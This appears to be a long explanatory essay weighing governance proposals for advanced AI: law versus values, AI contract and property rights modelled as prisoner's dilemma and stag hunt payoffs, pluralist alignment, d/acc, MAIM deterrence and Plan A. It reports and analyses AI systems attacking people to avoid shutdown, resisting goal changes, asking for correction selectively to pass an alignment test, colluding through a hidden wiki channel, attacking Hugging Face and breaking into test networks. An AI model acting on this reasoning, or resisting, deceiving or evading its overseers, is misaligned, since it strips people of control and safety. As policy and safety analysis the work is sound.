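
The economist Robin Hanson made this case in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009). He had asked his students what kind of robots they would want, and most wanted them weak, stupid, short-lived and easy to kill. At a workshop a few days earlier, two dozen experts had mostly agreed that it was very important for robots to have the right values. Hanson thought both groups were looking for the wrong qualities in robots.

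Hanson compared robots to immigrants. Someone forced to move abroad would want a country where their skills were in demand, goods were cheap and thieves were rare. They would not look for one with short, sickly people or study surveys of the inhabitants' values. He argued that people should judge newcomers to their own country in the same way, by whether they are productive and keep the law. If robots get what they want mainly by trading, people need not care much what robots want. Hanson allowed for some exceptions, since newcomers with the vote might overturn the law and very unhappy ones might revolt.

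Once robots are vastly more capable than people, human skills will be worth little. Hanson compared people at that stage to retirees choosing a country, who may have nothing to sell but can live well on their savings wherever the law protects property. He thought people could do the same among superhuman robots if the robots kept the peace with people under the same law they used among themselves. In such a rich economy, even a modest income would buy a comfortable life.

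This plan requires people to own something before their labour loses its value. Many people have few savings and live on what they earn. Unless governments gave everyone a share of the new wealth in time, the law would mostly protect those who were already rich.

One of Hanson's readers asked why engineers who could make robots value the law could not give them other human values too. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, a reply to Hanson's post, answers that outsiders can check rules much more easily than values. With some effort, an inspector can find out whether a company gave its workers proper toilet breaks, but nobody can work out whether its decisions about breaks were close to the best possible by some agreed set of values. Everyone except the programmer would have the same difficulty with a superhuman AI. The reply grants that an AI that wanted people to flourish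 would be worth far more to them than one that merely traded with them, and that values probably matter most if one system takes control of everything almost at once. It favours law if AI improves in steps and it takes a long time for any system to become more powerful than all of human society.

The point about checking looks even stronger in 2026, now that AISI has found models becoming harder to monitor. But enforcement requires deterring violations as well as detecting them. After the Hugging Face incident, people could say which rules OpenAI's agents had broken, but agents that will sacrifice themselves for their group are hard to deter.

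### Filling the gaps in an AI's goals

A law-abiding AI also has to work out what people expect in cases nobody wrote down. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares this to the problem of incomplete contracts, which economists and lawyers have studied for decades. In reinforcement learning, developers give an AI a reward function, which assigns a value to every action in every situation. A complete contract would do the same for a human worker by stating the pay for anything the worker might do in any situation.

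People usually cannot write a contract that covers every case. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but it omits what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas are rotten. People leave gaps because they cannot foresee every case, drafting costs money, courts cannot verify some facts, or they expect to renegotiate when they know more. Developers leave gaps in reward functions for similar reasons. OpenAI once rewarded an AI for points in a boat-racing game, and the AI learned to circle the targets and collect points without finishing the race.

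Human contracts work despite their gaps because courts and customs fill them. Suppose a worker earns a fee for each box carried across a room, and a vase is in the way. The contract does not mention the vase, but the worker walks around it because breaking it could lead to a bill, a lost job, a bad reputation or shame. A robot whose reward depends only on boxes will knock the vase over. A rule against breaking vases would not solve the problem. If the boxes held urgent supplies for injured people, most communities would want the worker to ignore the vase, unless perhaps it was sacred to the patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want AI that can predict what a particular community would condemn and count that against an action when deciding what to do.

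Institutions are part of alignment, not a replacement for it. Fines and exclusion restrain people from outside, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think such penalties would be hard to transfer to AI, and they rely more on an equivalent of guilt, which engineers would have to build. A reader of *Learning societal values from law*, a LessWrong post on teaching AI through law, objected that the hard part is getting AI to care what people want, since a capable system will understand it anyway. An AI could predict exactly what a court would decide and use that to avoid getting caught.

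Economists' work on contracts offers practical lessons. Paying teachers by their pupils' test scores can lead them to neglect what the tests do not measure, so a fixed salary may work better. Kutasov and colleagues found a similar risk in training a model on cases that closely resemble its safety tests.

The same literature suggests that an AI's willingness to ask for human correction might reveal how well aligned it is, because a misaligned AI loses more from being corrected than an aligned one does. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield warn that a system could exploit this test by asking only about decisions on which it already agreed with its overseers. They also expect that very capable systems might resist changes to their goals, and that people might have to compensate them, much as one party to a contract pays the other to accept new terms. This would work only if the AI wanted something people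 could offer and believed they would provide it.

### How contracts change the best move

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose a law that could meet both conditions by giving advanced AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies already can. They leave aside whether AI is conscious, because their aim is to protect people. The proposal covers systems that have roughly human abilities, plan ahead and have goals at odds with ours.

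Today, an AI is its developer's property. A company that finds a system pursuing the wrong goals will shut it down or retrain it, and the authorities would help if the system resisted. A system that foresees this has reason to attack first, and people who expect an attack have reason to shut it down or retrain it sooner. Salib and Goldstein model this situation with the payoffs below, where only the relative sizes matter.

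| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | AI 1,000, humans 1,000 | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | AI 3,000, humans 3,000 |

An attack here is any attempt to permanently disempower the other side, including shutting an AI down. If humans attack, the AI gets a payoff of 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans hold back, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. The AI does better by attacking whatever humans do, and the same is true for humans. So both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if neither attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening the AI with punishment does not help, because it already expects to lose everything.

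Under a law against deleting AI systems, humans could still make the AI work mostly for them, but they would have to leave it something, say 1,500 of the 5,000 that a one-sided victory is worth. The AI would then do better by obeying than by fighting for 1,000, and humans would keep 3,500, more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. But the law works only if a one-sided victory is worth more than 4,000, because the AI needs more than 1,000 and humans need more than 3,000. The AI would also have reason to doubt that humans would keep the law, since they would gain by breaking it.

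A contract is easier to believe in because both sides gain from keeping it. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it liked. Without courts, each side would do best to take what the other offered and give nothing back, so they would not trade. If either could sue, each would do better to keep the contract. In Salib and Goldstein's example, an honest trade is worth 3 to each side, while a broken contract is worth 2 and no trade is worth 1.

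No court could enforce a promise not to destroy the other side, since there might be nobody left to sue. The law can only protect ordinary trades, and these have to add up to more than victory is worth. A trade worth 3 looks trivial beside a prize of 5,000, but the two sides can keep trading, whereas a victory happens once. After *n* trades each side has gained 3*n*, and

3*n* > 5,000 when *n* is at least 1,667.

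If the two sides expect to trade at least that many times, the payoffs become:

| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | AI 1,000, humans 1,000 | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI trades | AI 0, humans 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

People and AI now each do best to trade if they expect the other to trade, but still do best to attack if they expect an attack. This is a stag hunt, like the one Carlsmith describes between countries, so peace depends on each side expecting it from the other. Salib and Goldstein would therefore grant the rights early, while people could still force AI to work for them. Giving up that advantage would be a sacrifice, and so would signal that people meant to keep their word.

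The figure of 1,667 assumes uninterrupted trade. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting future gains would generally just increase the number of trades needed, but this is true only if the discount is small. If each trade has a probability *d* of being the last, the expected total is 3/*d*, which exceeds 5,000 only if *d* is below 0.06 per cent. With one trade a day, that means less than about a 20 per cent chance of trade ending within a year. An AI that expected people to replace it next year, or expected to outgrow its need for them, would do better to attack. The exact threshold depends on invented payoffs, but there is a threshold in any version of the model.

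Salib and Goldstein also expect that people would withdraw the rights if AI did something terrible. They say this to reassure people who worry about granting rights too soon, but it also gives an AI less reason to keep the peace. If another system could end all trade by frightening the public, no AI could count on the long future that makes peace worthwhile.

Some evidence from human affairs supports the idea that trade promotes peace. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. One review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. But these cases involve people with similar abilities who could all hurt one another, and even under those conditions trade did not always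 prevent war. Britain and Germany went to war in 1914 although they were major trading partners.

Salib and Goldstein limit the rights they propose because they think that rights to reproduce, to improve themselves or to keep their affairs private would make AI systems more dangerous. But once an AI owns property, a court can take some of it away. Salib and Goldstein would set fines according to how much a violation helped an AI move towards becoming uncontrollable, even if it had not yet harmed anyone.

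### Living with disagreement

Salib and Goldstein's model has only two players, but real societies contain thousands of groups that disagree with each other. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt*, start from this disagreement and expect it to last. They reject the assumption, which they find in much alignment research, that rational people with enough time and information would eventually agree on a single ethics. An example is Yudkowsky's 2004 idea of making AI pursue humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what we would want if we knew more and thought faster. Leibo and colleagues compare the assumption to Euclid's parallel axiom, which geometers can replace and still get a consistent geometry.

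People disagree about whether fairness means equal shares, help for those in need or rewards for effort, and more education does not seem to settle it. They can still live together because they have traffic laws, courts, parliaments and habits of compromise. Someone who loses a lawsuit may accept the ruling without agreeing with it, out of respect for the court, fear of the police or habit.

Leibo and colleagues want AI to fit into this arrangement. A system should adjust its behavior to its setting, because a rude joke that suits a comedy writer's assistant would be out of place in technical support. Communities should help set the rules for the AI they use, and the AI should keep learning from their approval and disapproval. Authority over it should be divided among users, app developers, platforms and regulators.

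Supporters of this approach expect some powerful AI systems to seek power, as some people do. Because removing that motive may be impossible, they would focus on preventing any AI, person or alliance from gaining too much power. Many authorities would monitor and punish attempts to do so. This approach treats rogue AI and the concentration of power as one problem.

Leibo and colleagues' argument is a good reply to anyone who would build AI around a single moral theory. It is less useful against misalignment, meaning AI that does not do what its developers or users intend. Preventing that does not require people to agree on ethics, and a system could behave appropriately in every setting while pursuing a goal they did not intend. In case AI becomes able to manipulate or ignore people's feedback, Leibo and colleagues say that feedback should be decentralized and should grow stronger under attempts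 to manipulate it. That describes what is needed, but nobody has yet shown how to achieve it with systems more capable than their overseers.

They argue more persuasively that even a narrow goal requires institutions for managing disagreement. Everyone may want to prevent human extinction, but someone has to decide which sacrifices are acceptable and who will make them, and countries that make none would benefit too. Those who want an AI treaty therefore need these institutions before they have anything to enforce.

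### Slow adoption as protection

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also trust institutions, but because they see AI as a tool, like electricity or the internet, rather than another party to live with. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they expect AI to remain a tool and more and more human work to consist of controlling it.

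*AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes inventing a method, turning it into products and getting people to adopt them, each of which happens at its own pace. In fields where mistakes are dangerous, adoption lags decades behind what the technology can do, because organisations and regulators move slowly. In slides for a talk, Narayanan said AI's transformative effects would unfold "over decades", which would give institutions time to adapt. The essay's main advice is to build resilience, so that society can withstand many kinds of harm, instead of relying entirely on preventing one event. Narayanan and Kapoor think drastic measures to stop an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things worse. They present all this as the median outcome and admit it is uncertain.

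The 2026 evidence on adoption is mixed. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September, up from 100 million for ChatGPT in 2023. But user numbers are weak evidence of how much of a hospital's or a court's work AI does. Test scores can also mislead. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of easy questions correctly on a single try. The average fell to 86 per cent when the models had to be right every time, on repeated tries and slightly changed questions. A hospital could reasonably wait for that figure to improve before adopting AI.

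AI capabilities, however, are advancing within months. In April 2026, Anthropic judged its Mythos model too dangerous to release because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. It was also the first model to break into AISI's small, weakly defended test network. By December, two OpenAI models had broken into the institute's hardest network in every completed run, though their safeguards were off, no one was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave them some extra access. Slow institutions delay protection as well as danger, and repairs have lagged behind these advances. *Infosecurity Magazine* reported in November that Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI listed 217 as fixed and another 4,866 as sent to the software's maintainers.

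Forecasts also put the automation of office work years rather than decades away. Even in the slower variant of the AI Futures Project's model, AI does nearly all office work by early 2029, though that date could be badly wrong.

The larger problem for Narayanan and Kapoor is that the most dangerous uses of AI may not depend on cautious institutions adopting it. An AI company can use a new model to help build its successor without approval from a hospital board or a licensing office. OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face even though it had not adopted them. *AI is not normal technology*, a critical essay on LessWrong, adds that AI's effects can be gradual at first but not stay gradual. The essay accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be right, but for the opposite reason. It argues that because AI is not normal, slowing down defensive work while adversaries speed up would be especially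 dangerous.

Resilience is useful whether AI spreads slowly or quickly. But slow adoption elsewhere hardly affects how fast AI companies improve their own models, so it is not a good reason to leave those companies unrestricted.

### When one side no longer needs the other

Law restrains people because they need each other or because others can punish them. A superintelligence might not need people, since it might do every useful job better than they can. It could also be impossible to arrest or shut down, in which case a court could not enforce a ruling against it.

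Salib and Goldstein give two reasons for peace, the cost of war and the gains from trade, and a simple inequality can combine them. Suppose an AI owns a share *s* of the world's resources and would win a war with probability *q*. A war would destroy a share *c* of everything, and the loser would get nothing. Let *T* be the value of all the AI's future trade with people, as a fraction of the world's resources. Peace is then the better choice for the AI if

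*s* + *T* > *q* × (1 − *c*).

In Salib and Goldstein's example of a war, each side has an even chance of winning and the fighting destroys 20 per cent of everything. An AI that fought could expect to end up with 40 per cent of what the world held before the war, so if it already owned half the world, it would prefer peace even without trade. But if it had a 99 per cent chance of winning and the war would destroy only 1 per cent, it could expect to end up with about 98 per cent. The same AI would then keep the peace only if trade with people was worth nearly half of everything in the world. Salib and Goldstein accept that granting rights to a system this powerful would make no difference, since we would be "dead either way."

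They do think people may have something to sell for longer than most expect, because of comparative advantage. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her taxes in half an hour, while an accountant needs an hour and charges $300. The lawyer still hires the accountant, because half an hour of her time is worth $500. Similarly, an AI might pay people to maintain its servers so that it could use its chips for something it valued more.

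Whether an AI would gain from trading with people depends on what it is short of. A shortage of AI chips would leave room for trade, because people can live without them. But people need energy to survive, and Salib and Goldstein admit that an AI short of energy would do better to take it all and let people starve. Even if trade continued, wages might be very low. If an AI could do an hour of human work with ten cents' worth of computing, no employer would have an economic reason to pay a person more than ten cents for it.

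Laws that work well among the powerful may not protect the weak. Human laws help keep the peace among people but treat cattle as property. Salib and Goldstein themselves cite factory farming as evidence that people seldom grant rights out of kindness when doing so requires sacrifice. Owning property hasn't always protected people either. The Portuguese Inquisition targeted wealthy merchants of Jewish descent and seized everything they owned. The king and nobles could do little to stop it, even though it hurt trade in general because foreign merchants couldn't recover loans to people in its prisons. People could also lose their influence through gradual disempowerment, without anyone breaking the law.

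### Many AIs instead of one

Hanson's retirees might be safe because they own so little. If people held 1 per cent of the world's resources and an AI held the rest, *s* would be 0.99, which is more than 0.98, so even the very powerful AI in the example would prefer peace without any trade. But the margin is tiny, and it disappears if the AI can take the last 1 per cent without destroying anything.

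Salib and Goldstein reply that only an extraordinarily powerful AI could fight with so little loss to itself. It would need weapons that killed people without damaging anything useful, and that worked before anyone could sabotage the chip factories in response. An AI could therefore be far more capable than people and still have reason to keep the peace. But AI companies want to build systems with no upper limit on capability, and systems that help design their successors may pass quickly through the range in which they still have that reason. Salib and Goldstein concede that rights would increase the danger if an AI used the time and money it gained from them to grow beyond control. They would forbid AI to improve itself without human oversight and invest in defensive technology.

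The most promising reply is that a superintelligence may have to live with others as strong as itself. One of Hanson's readers pointed out that competition was how societies stopped powerful people from cheating everybody else, and thought it might work again if many AI systems competed with each other. If one AI robbed people, the others would see that it might rob them too, and would have a reason to stop it. It is therefore very important that the same law covers people and AI systems, so that AI systems protecting their own property would also keep people safe.

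The protection fails if the systems collude, so it depends on how many of them decide independently. Copies of one model may not. Salib and Goldstein treat all AI systems as a single player partly because copies that share goals and can coordinate would act as one. Suppose a plot against people fails if any system refuses to join, and each system has a 70 per cent chance of joining. Five independent systems would all join about 17 per cent of the time, while a million copies that always made the same choice would all join 70 per cent of the time.

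Independent AI systems could also make an exception to the law, agreeing to respect each other's property but divide up everyone else's, as human elites have often done. Such a plot would be harder to hide if AI systems had no privacy rights, but overseers would still have to find every channel the systems used, such as the wiki that OpenAI's agents turned into a message board.

AI systems from different companies may be less independent than they look. Developers use similar methods and train on much of the same text, and some train their models on the outputs of rivals' models. Letting each community customize its own AI, as Leibo and colleagues suggest, would add little protection if all the versions came from the same underlying model. A government that relied on competition among AI systems would therefore have to check how similar the systems were, as well as how many companies sold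 them. It would also need some systems that could be trusted to report a plot, and building those is an alignment problem.

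## Spreading power or concentrating it

Competition among AI systems can protect people only while no single company or government controls them all. But one dangerous system could cause a catastrophe, and preventing everyone from building one requires an authority that can overrule any company or government. That authority could become the tyranny that competition was meant to prevent.

The three main candidates for a lasting end state, which resolve this conflict differently, are an indefinite moratorium, a single enforcer that uses advanced AI to keep everyone else from building a rival, and a world where many people have powerful AI but defence stays ahead of attack.

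A good end state should be secure, so that people can expect it to last for hundreds or thousands of years. It should preserve options, so that people can change course if they discover a mistake. It should also be plausible, reachable by steps that don't depend on luck.

The security test is very hard to pass. An arrangement with a constant 0.1 per cent chance of failing each year would last 1,000 years on average, but one with a 1 per cent chance would last only 100. A few decades without failure are weak evidence of which rate is closer to the truth. Two rival countries have had nuclear weapons since 1949, and if the risk of nuclear war had been 1 per cent a year, the world would still have had a 46 per cent chance of avoiding one so far.

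A moratorium preserves options because people can lift it, but as AI methods improve, inspectors would eventually have to search homes for dangerous computers. The other two end states avoid that problem in opposite ways.

### A single enforcer

In *The Bomb and Civilization* (1945), when only the United States had nuclear weapons, Bertrand Russell proposed that it use its temporary superiority to insist on disarmament everywhere else, except among close allies. He thought this might take one or two wars, but expected them to be short. The American monopoly ended four years later. A monopoly on advanced AI might last much longer, because its owner could use the AI to find and stop rivals before they caught up.

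A single enforcer could be very secure, and nobody else would have to agree to it. It is weakest at preserving options, because if its makers gave it the wrong goals or put the wrong people in charge, there might be no way to correct the mistake. Samuel Hammond, who wrote the essay series *AI and Leviathan*, argues for a "bounded" enforcer that people would continue to control. This would make some mistakes easier to correct, but an ambitious leader could then seize control of the enforcer.

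Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the enforcer's AI has the wrong goals and, separately, a 20 per cent chance that the people in charge abuse it. The plan then has a 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 per cent, chance of success. A treaty with only a 30 per cent chance of lasting could do about as well if people could try something else after it failed, and that worked half the time. Their total chance of success would be 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5, or 65 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show how much it can be worth to survive a failure. People would lose that second chance if the treaty failed because somebody had secretly built a superintelligence that nobody controls.

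### Why many holders might be safer

Vitalik Buterin, a cofounder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed a way to reach the third end state in *My techno-optimism* (2023). The essay was a reply to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, according to Fortune (2023). Buterin shared much of Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology, but thought AI was fundamentally different from other technologies and required unusual care. He called his approach d/acc, where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized or differential.

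Buterin (2025) restated the idea a year later in *d/acc*. He argued that people should speed up technologies that help them defend themselves more than they help anyone do harm. He also favoured technologies that distribute power, so that no elite decides what is true or good on everyone's behalf. Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site, quotes his complaint that both camps in the AI debate have too many plans to save the world by giving a small group "extreme and opaque power".

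Suppose each holder of powerful AI independently has a 10 per cent chance of being malicious or reckless.

| Number of holders | Chance that at least one is bad | Chance that most are bad |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 3% |
| 5 | 41% | 1% |
| 15 | 79% | less than 0.01% |

If the good holders can stop a bad one, people are in danger only when most holders are bad, and five holders are about ten times safer than one. If a single bad holder can cause a catastrophe, five holders are four times more dangerous than one. Defensive technology matters so much to Buterin's argument because it could move the world from the second situation to the first.

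In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Buterin's list of priorities in 2026. It includes cryptography, formal verification (proving mathematically that a program meets its specification), secure and open hardware, protection against pandemics, reliable supplies of food and other basics, and better ways for the public to work out what is true. Buterin thinks all of this is worth doing whether AI is an ordinary technology or superintelligence arrives by 2030. Mowshowitz agrees that the work is useful but does not expect it to be enough against superintelligence.

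As an end state, defence that outpaces attack would preserve options, because people could adopt even a dangerous technology once they had protection against it. How to get there is less clear. Companies earn little by protecting people who are not their customers, so governments would have to pay for much of the work. People also often can't tell in advance whether a technology will help defenders or attackers more. A program that finds security flaws can help a computer's owner or an attacker. If defence can stay ahead only when countries slow the riskiest AI, it requires the same agreements as a moratorium.

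### Software flaws and viruses

Cybersecurity gives the best evidence so far about what happens when AI helps both attackers and defenders. Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) that researchers had recorded more than 100,000 flaws by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploited stayed at about 1.4 per cent, so the number they exploited also roughly doubled, to about 1,400.

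Large companies can fix flaws quickly. Microsoft fixed more in October 2026 than in any earlier full year, according to *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs on Security, October 2026). The backlog in Anthropic's ledger suggests that many other maintainers cannot keep up. Meanwhile, attacks have become cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardest test network at a median cost of $168, though nobody was actively defending the network.

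Whether defenders win depends partly on who gets the best tools first. Suppose defenders can use a new model two months before attackers have one as good, but need six months to fix the flaws it finds and get the fixes to users. Attackers then have four months to exploit those flaws. Cutting the six months to two would remove the danger, at least for the flaws that defenders find.

Giving defenders a head start means keeping the model from almost everyone else for a while, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Defence can therefore require some concentration of power, because somebody has to choose who gets the model early. A company that protected some countries' hospitals and power stations before others' would gain considerable influence over their governments. That is much less worrying if the head start lasts two months than if it is permanent.

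In the long run, software may favour the defender. A fix costs almost nothing to copy, and formal verification can rule out whole classes of flaws. Biology is less promising, because protecting eight billion people takes much longer than updating software. The first Covid-19 vaccine was authorised about 11 months after the virus's genome was published. Carlsmith worries that defences may not improve fast enough to keep up as AI makes biological weapons easier to produce.

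Biological defences don't have to be perfect, though. An outbreak shrinks when each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. If each would normally infect three people, defences must prevent more than two-thirds of infections. For a disease like measles, where each person might infect 15, they must prevent more than 93 per cent. Suppose cleaner indoor air prevents half of infections and masks prevent half of the rest. The first disease would die out, because each person would infect an average of only 0.75 others, but the second would still spread quickly, because each would infect 3.75.

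Cleaner air protects people without anyone watching what biologists do, so it is a good example of what Buterin wants. But builders have to install the equipment before an outbreak, and an attacker could choose a virus that the equipment does not stop. Strong defences in one field can sometimes make up for weak ones in another. Cannons made castles useless, for example, but may not have made war as a whole easier for attackers. Still, it is hard to see how secure software would make up for weak defences against a pandemic. Until biological defences are much better, there is a strong case for keeping AI's most dangerous biological abilities from the public, even if most other abilities spread widely.

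### The case for fewer hands

The same reasoning favours fewer developers whenever one failure could be catastrophic. A regulator overseeing three developers can put experts inside each company and learn its methods well. If there are 100 developers in 30 countries, something can go wrong in many more places, and everyone's safety depends on the least careful regulator.

Within one country, strict supervision doesn't have to concentrate control of AI itself. As Carlsmith points out, America's Federal Aviation Administration decides which planes are safe to fly without building any. An AI regulator could likewise approve or block new models while several companies continue to compete.

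Carlsmith thinks this separation is much harder to maintain between countries, because there is no neutral third party. Suppose an American company wants an international agency to approve a new model. Inspectors might need to know the company's most valuable methods to judge whether the model is safe. If some inspectors were Chinese, American officials would expect those methods to reach China's projects, including any secret ones.

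Governments could avoid this conflict by sharing all their methods, by merging their work into one international project, or by letting one country become strong enough to restrain the rest. Sharing methods would require the leading country to give up its advantage, and the other two options would put control of the best AI in very few hands. Carlsmith's most prominent worry about restraint is that it could concentrate power in this way. He also warns that a badly designed agreement could help authoritarian countries overtake democracies.

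He does not conclude that governments should leave AI alone, since an unrestrained race could concentrate power too. He suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies, requiring them to be open about their work, and setting expiry dates for their powers. These are sensible protections against abuse, but if the powers have an expiry date, would-be violators will also know how long to wait.

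Buterin's emergency brake is a more inventive compromise. Bitcoinist, another cryptocurrency news site, quotes his 2025 proposal for a "soft pause", which he would support if he became convinced that making people liable for harm was not enough. Chips in the most powerful computers would stop working unless several international bodies signed an approval every week. In an emergency, this could cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. If the speed of AI research varies with the square root of computing power, a two-year cut of 99 per cent would allow about two and a half months of ordinary progress, while a cut of 90 per cent would allow nearly eight.

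In Buterin's design, one set of signatures would serve for every machine, so the signing bodies could not stop some users and exempt others. Anyone who used a shutdown against a rival would stop their own side too. This makes the shutdown power much less useful to a would-be dictator than an inspectorate that can approve one company and close another. It also makes a shutdown so disruptive that governments might hesitate to use it until they were certain of the danger.

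### Deterrence by sabotage

Rival countries might also restrain each other without any central authority. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue that if one country seemed close to using AI to dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project with cyberattacks or, if necessary, bombs. They expect this threat to deter any country from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

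Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answered critics by arguing that no superpower would stay passive while a rival gained an insurmountable advantage. They concluded that threats of sabotage would arise anyway and that governments should try to make them stable. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that governments tell each other in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

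This arrangement would not spread power very widely, because a few countries would restrain one another and would have to keep everyone else out. The Center for AI Safety pairs deterrence with nonproliferation, which means keeping advanced chips, stolen models and dangerous abilities away from terrorists and other rogue actors.

Carlsmith sees an advantage in a system that grows out of existing rivalries, but calls it "dangerously unstable", partly because it depends on countries being unable to protect their projects from sabotage. Rivals would also have difficulty knowing when to strike. The title of Arnold (2025), *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, suggests that they may not be able to see the danger reliably. A radar station can detect a missile launch, but there is no equally clear sign that an AI project has become dangerous, and experts might disagree until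 it was too late.

Even a fairly good warning system could cause unnecessary attacks. Suppose that in a given year there is a 2 per cent chance that a rival has started a dangerous project. Intelligence agencies would detect such a project 90 per cent of the time, but in a year without one they would have a 5 per cent chance of raising a false alarm. When the alarm sounded, the chance that the project was real would be

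0.02 × 0.90 / (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 27 per cent.

Nearly three-quarters of attacks would therefore hit a country that had done nothing wrong. If agencies cut false alarms to 0.5 per cent a year, about 79 per cent of alarms would be real. Deterrence thus needs many of the same inspections as a treaty, so it saves less diplomacy than it first appears to.

### Plan A and its critics

Plan A includes a negotiated version of this threat, in which the United States and China could destroy each other's computing power. The plan is also the most serious attempt to slow AI while spreading it. According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by Tom Davidson, countries would hold these shares of the world's compute.

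| | Before the deal | In 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 80% | 35% |
| China | 8% | 20% |
| Rest of the world | 12% | 45% |

Companies would have to publish their methods so that companies in other countries could catch up. They could not release the weights of advanced models for anyone to run, because terrorists might use them to make biological weapons. Rodriguez and Cox describe the aim as spreading the technology's power widely while keeping the process reversible.

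Buterin told the plan's critics that it would let two to five parties stop everybody's computers, which he prefers to letting a few parties cut off people they dislike while exempting themselves. He called the plan naive, but said every other option might be even more naive if superintelligence were coming in 2030. Because he is unsure about that date, he suggested that both sides agree in advance on events that would justify a slowdown, such as unemployment above 25 per cent. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would keep to the agreement, since people have already passed many supposed AI red lines without stopping.

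Ramez Naam, another critic quoted by Mowshowitz, accepts that Plan A is meant to prevent authoritarian rule, but calls its proposals "profoundly authoritarian" and contrary to the spirit of the American constitution's protections for speech and privacy. He also doubts that AI will soon run out of control, which makes the restrictions much harder to justify. Someone who expects AI to run out of control soon could still share part of his worry, because the governments that carried out Plan A could keep the inspections and drop the provisions that limit their own power, and would have a strong incentive to do so. A group of governments that includes some democracies would be safer than one dictator, but its members could still agree to exclude everyone else.

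Spreading AI also makes its progress harder to slow. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one participant imagined an Indian company publishing an incomplete account of a new training method. The regulator in India approves the method, companies in Europe and America copy it, and by the time American officials notice signs that it makes models more deceptive, nobody can easily withdraw it. The participant doubted that such regulation could more than halve the speed of progress, and trusted governments much more to control chips and factories. One of the plan's authors has conceded that slowing new methods has to depend mostly on regulation, not on the duty to publish.

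Davidson's main criticism is that the race would be faster if the deal collapsed, which Kokotajlo also expects. Compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, while companies learned of powerful methods that they were forbidden to use. The table shows how long an intelligence explosion would take with the extra chips if it would take a year without them. It first uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times the compute makes the explosion five times faster, and then the square-root rule.

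| The deal collapses in | Fivefold for each tenfold | Square root of compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 15 days | 5 weeks |
| 2040 | 14 hours | 4 days |

Some experiments take a fixed time however many chips researchers have, so the shortest times are probably too extreme. But even five weeks would leave very little time for diplomacy. Davidson adds that spreading compute increases the number of companies and countries able to start such an explosion. How much this matters depends on what would happen without Plan A. A faster race is hardly worse than an ordinary one that would almost certainly kill everyone, but Plan A could greatly increase the danger if chip shortages would have kept the race slow and the risk of extinction at 10 per cent.

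The threat to destroy a cheater's computers is meant to prevent this, but Davidson doubts it would work. Inspectors might take days to detect a violation, and the cheater could use that time to copy its models elsewhere and prepare to defend its data centres. A third power makes the threat even less reliable. If Europe had to build some data centres within China's reach and others within America's, America would depend on China to destroy the ones within China's reach, and China and Europe could cheat together.

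Davidson worries most that nobody would carry out the threat. Nuclear deterrence works when both sides refrain from attacking, but here one side has to attack, knowing it will lose its own data centres in return. It would also have to destroy factories and robots, or the cheater could quickly rebuild. By 2040, the attack and the retaliation could destroy most of both countries' physical economies. China would have a further reason to hesitate, because it could go from having more than half as much compute as the United States to having a tenth as much. This would happen if the only compute to survive was what each country held in protected storage, which would be divided roughly as compute was before the deal.

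As a possible remedy, Davidson suggests letting very reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval. This would make the threat more believable. But a plan designed to avoid a single enforcer would then depend on something very close to one, a machine that could destroy much of the world economy and that people might be unable to stop if it made a mistake.

Like one reader of the plan's announcement, Davidson would rather freeze the supply of chips first and let methods improve slowly. He admits that better methods leak to secret projects more easily than chips do, and that large models that reason in readable text are probably safer than smaller ones that reason in a form nobody can read. He still leans towards freezing chips because that choice is easier to reverse. Governments could allow more factories later, whereas reversing Plan A would require them to persuade people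 to destroy factories and data centres worth trillions of dollars.

He also fears that if Plan A brought China level with the United States, China could then win a race, perhaps leaving one dictator in charge of the world. But he thinks Plan A would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it would raise this risk. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* calls his criticism constructive.

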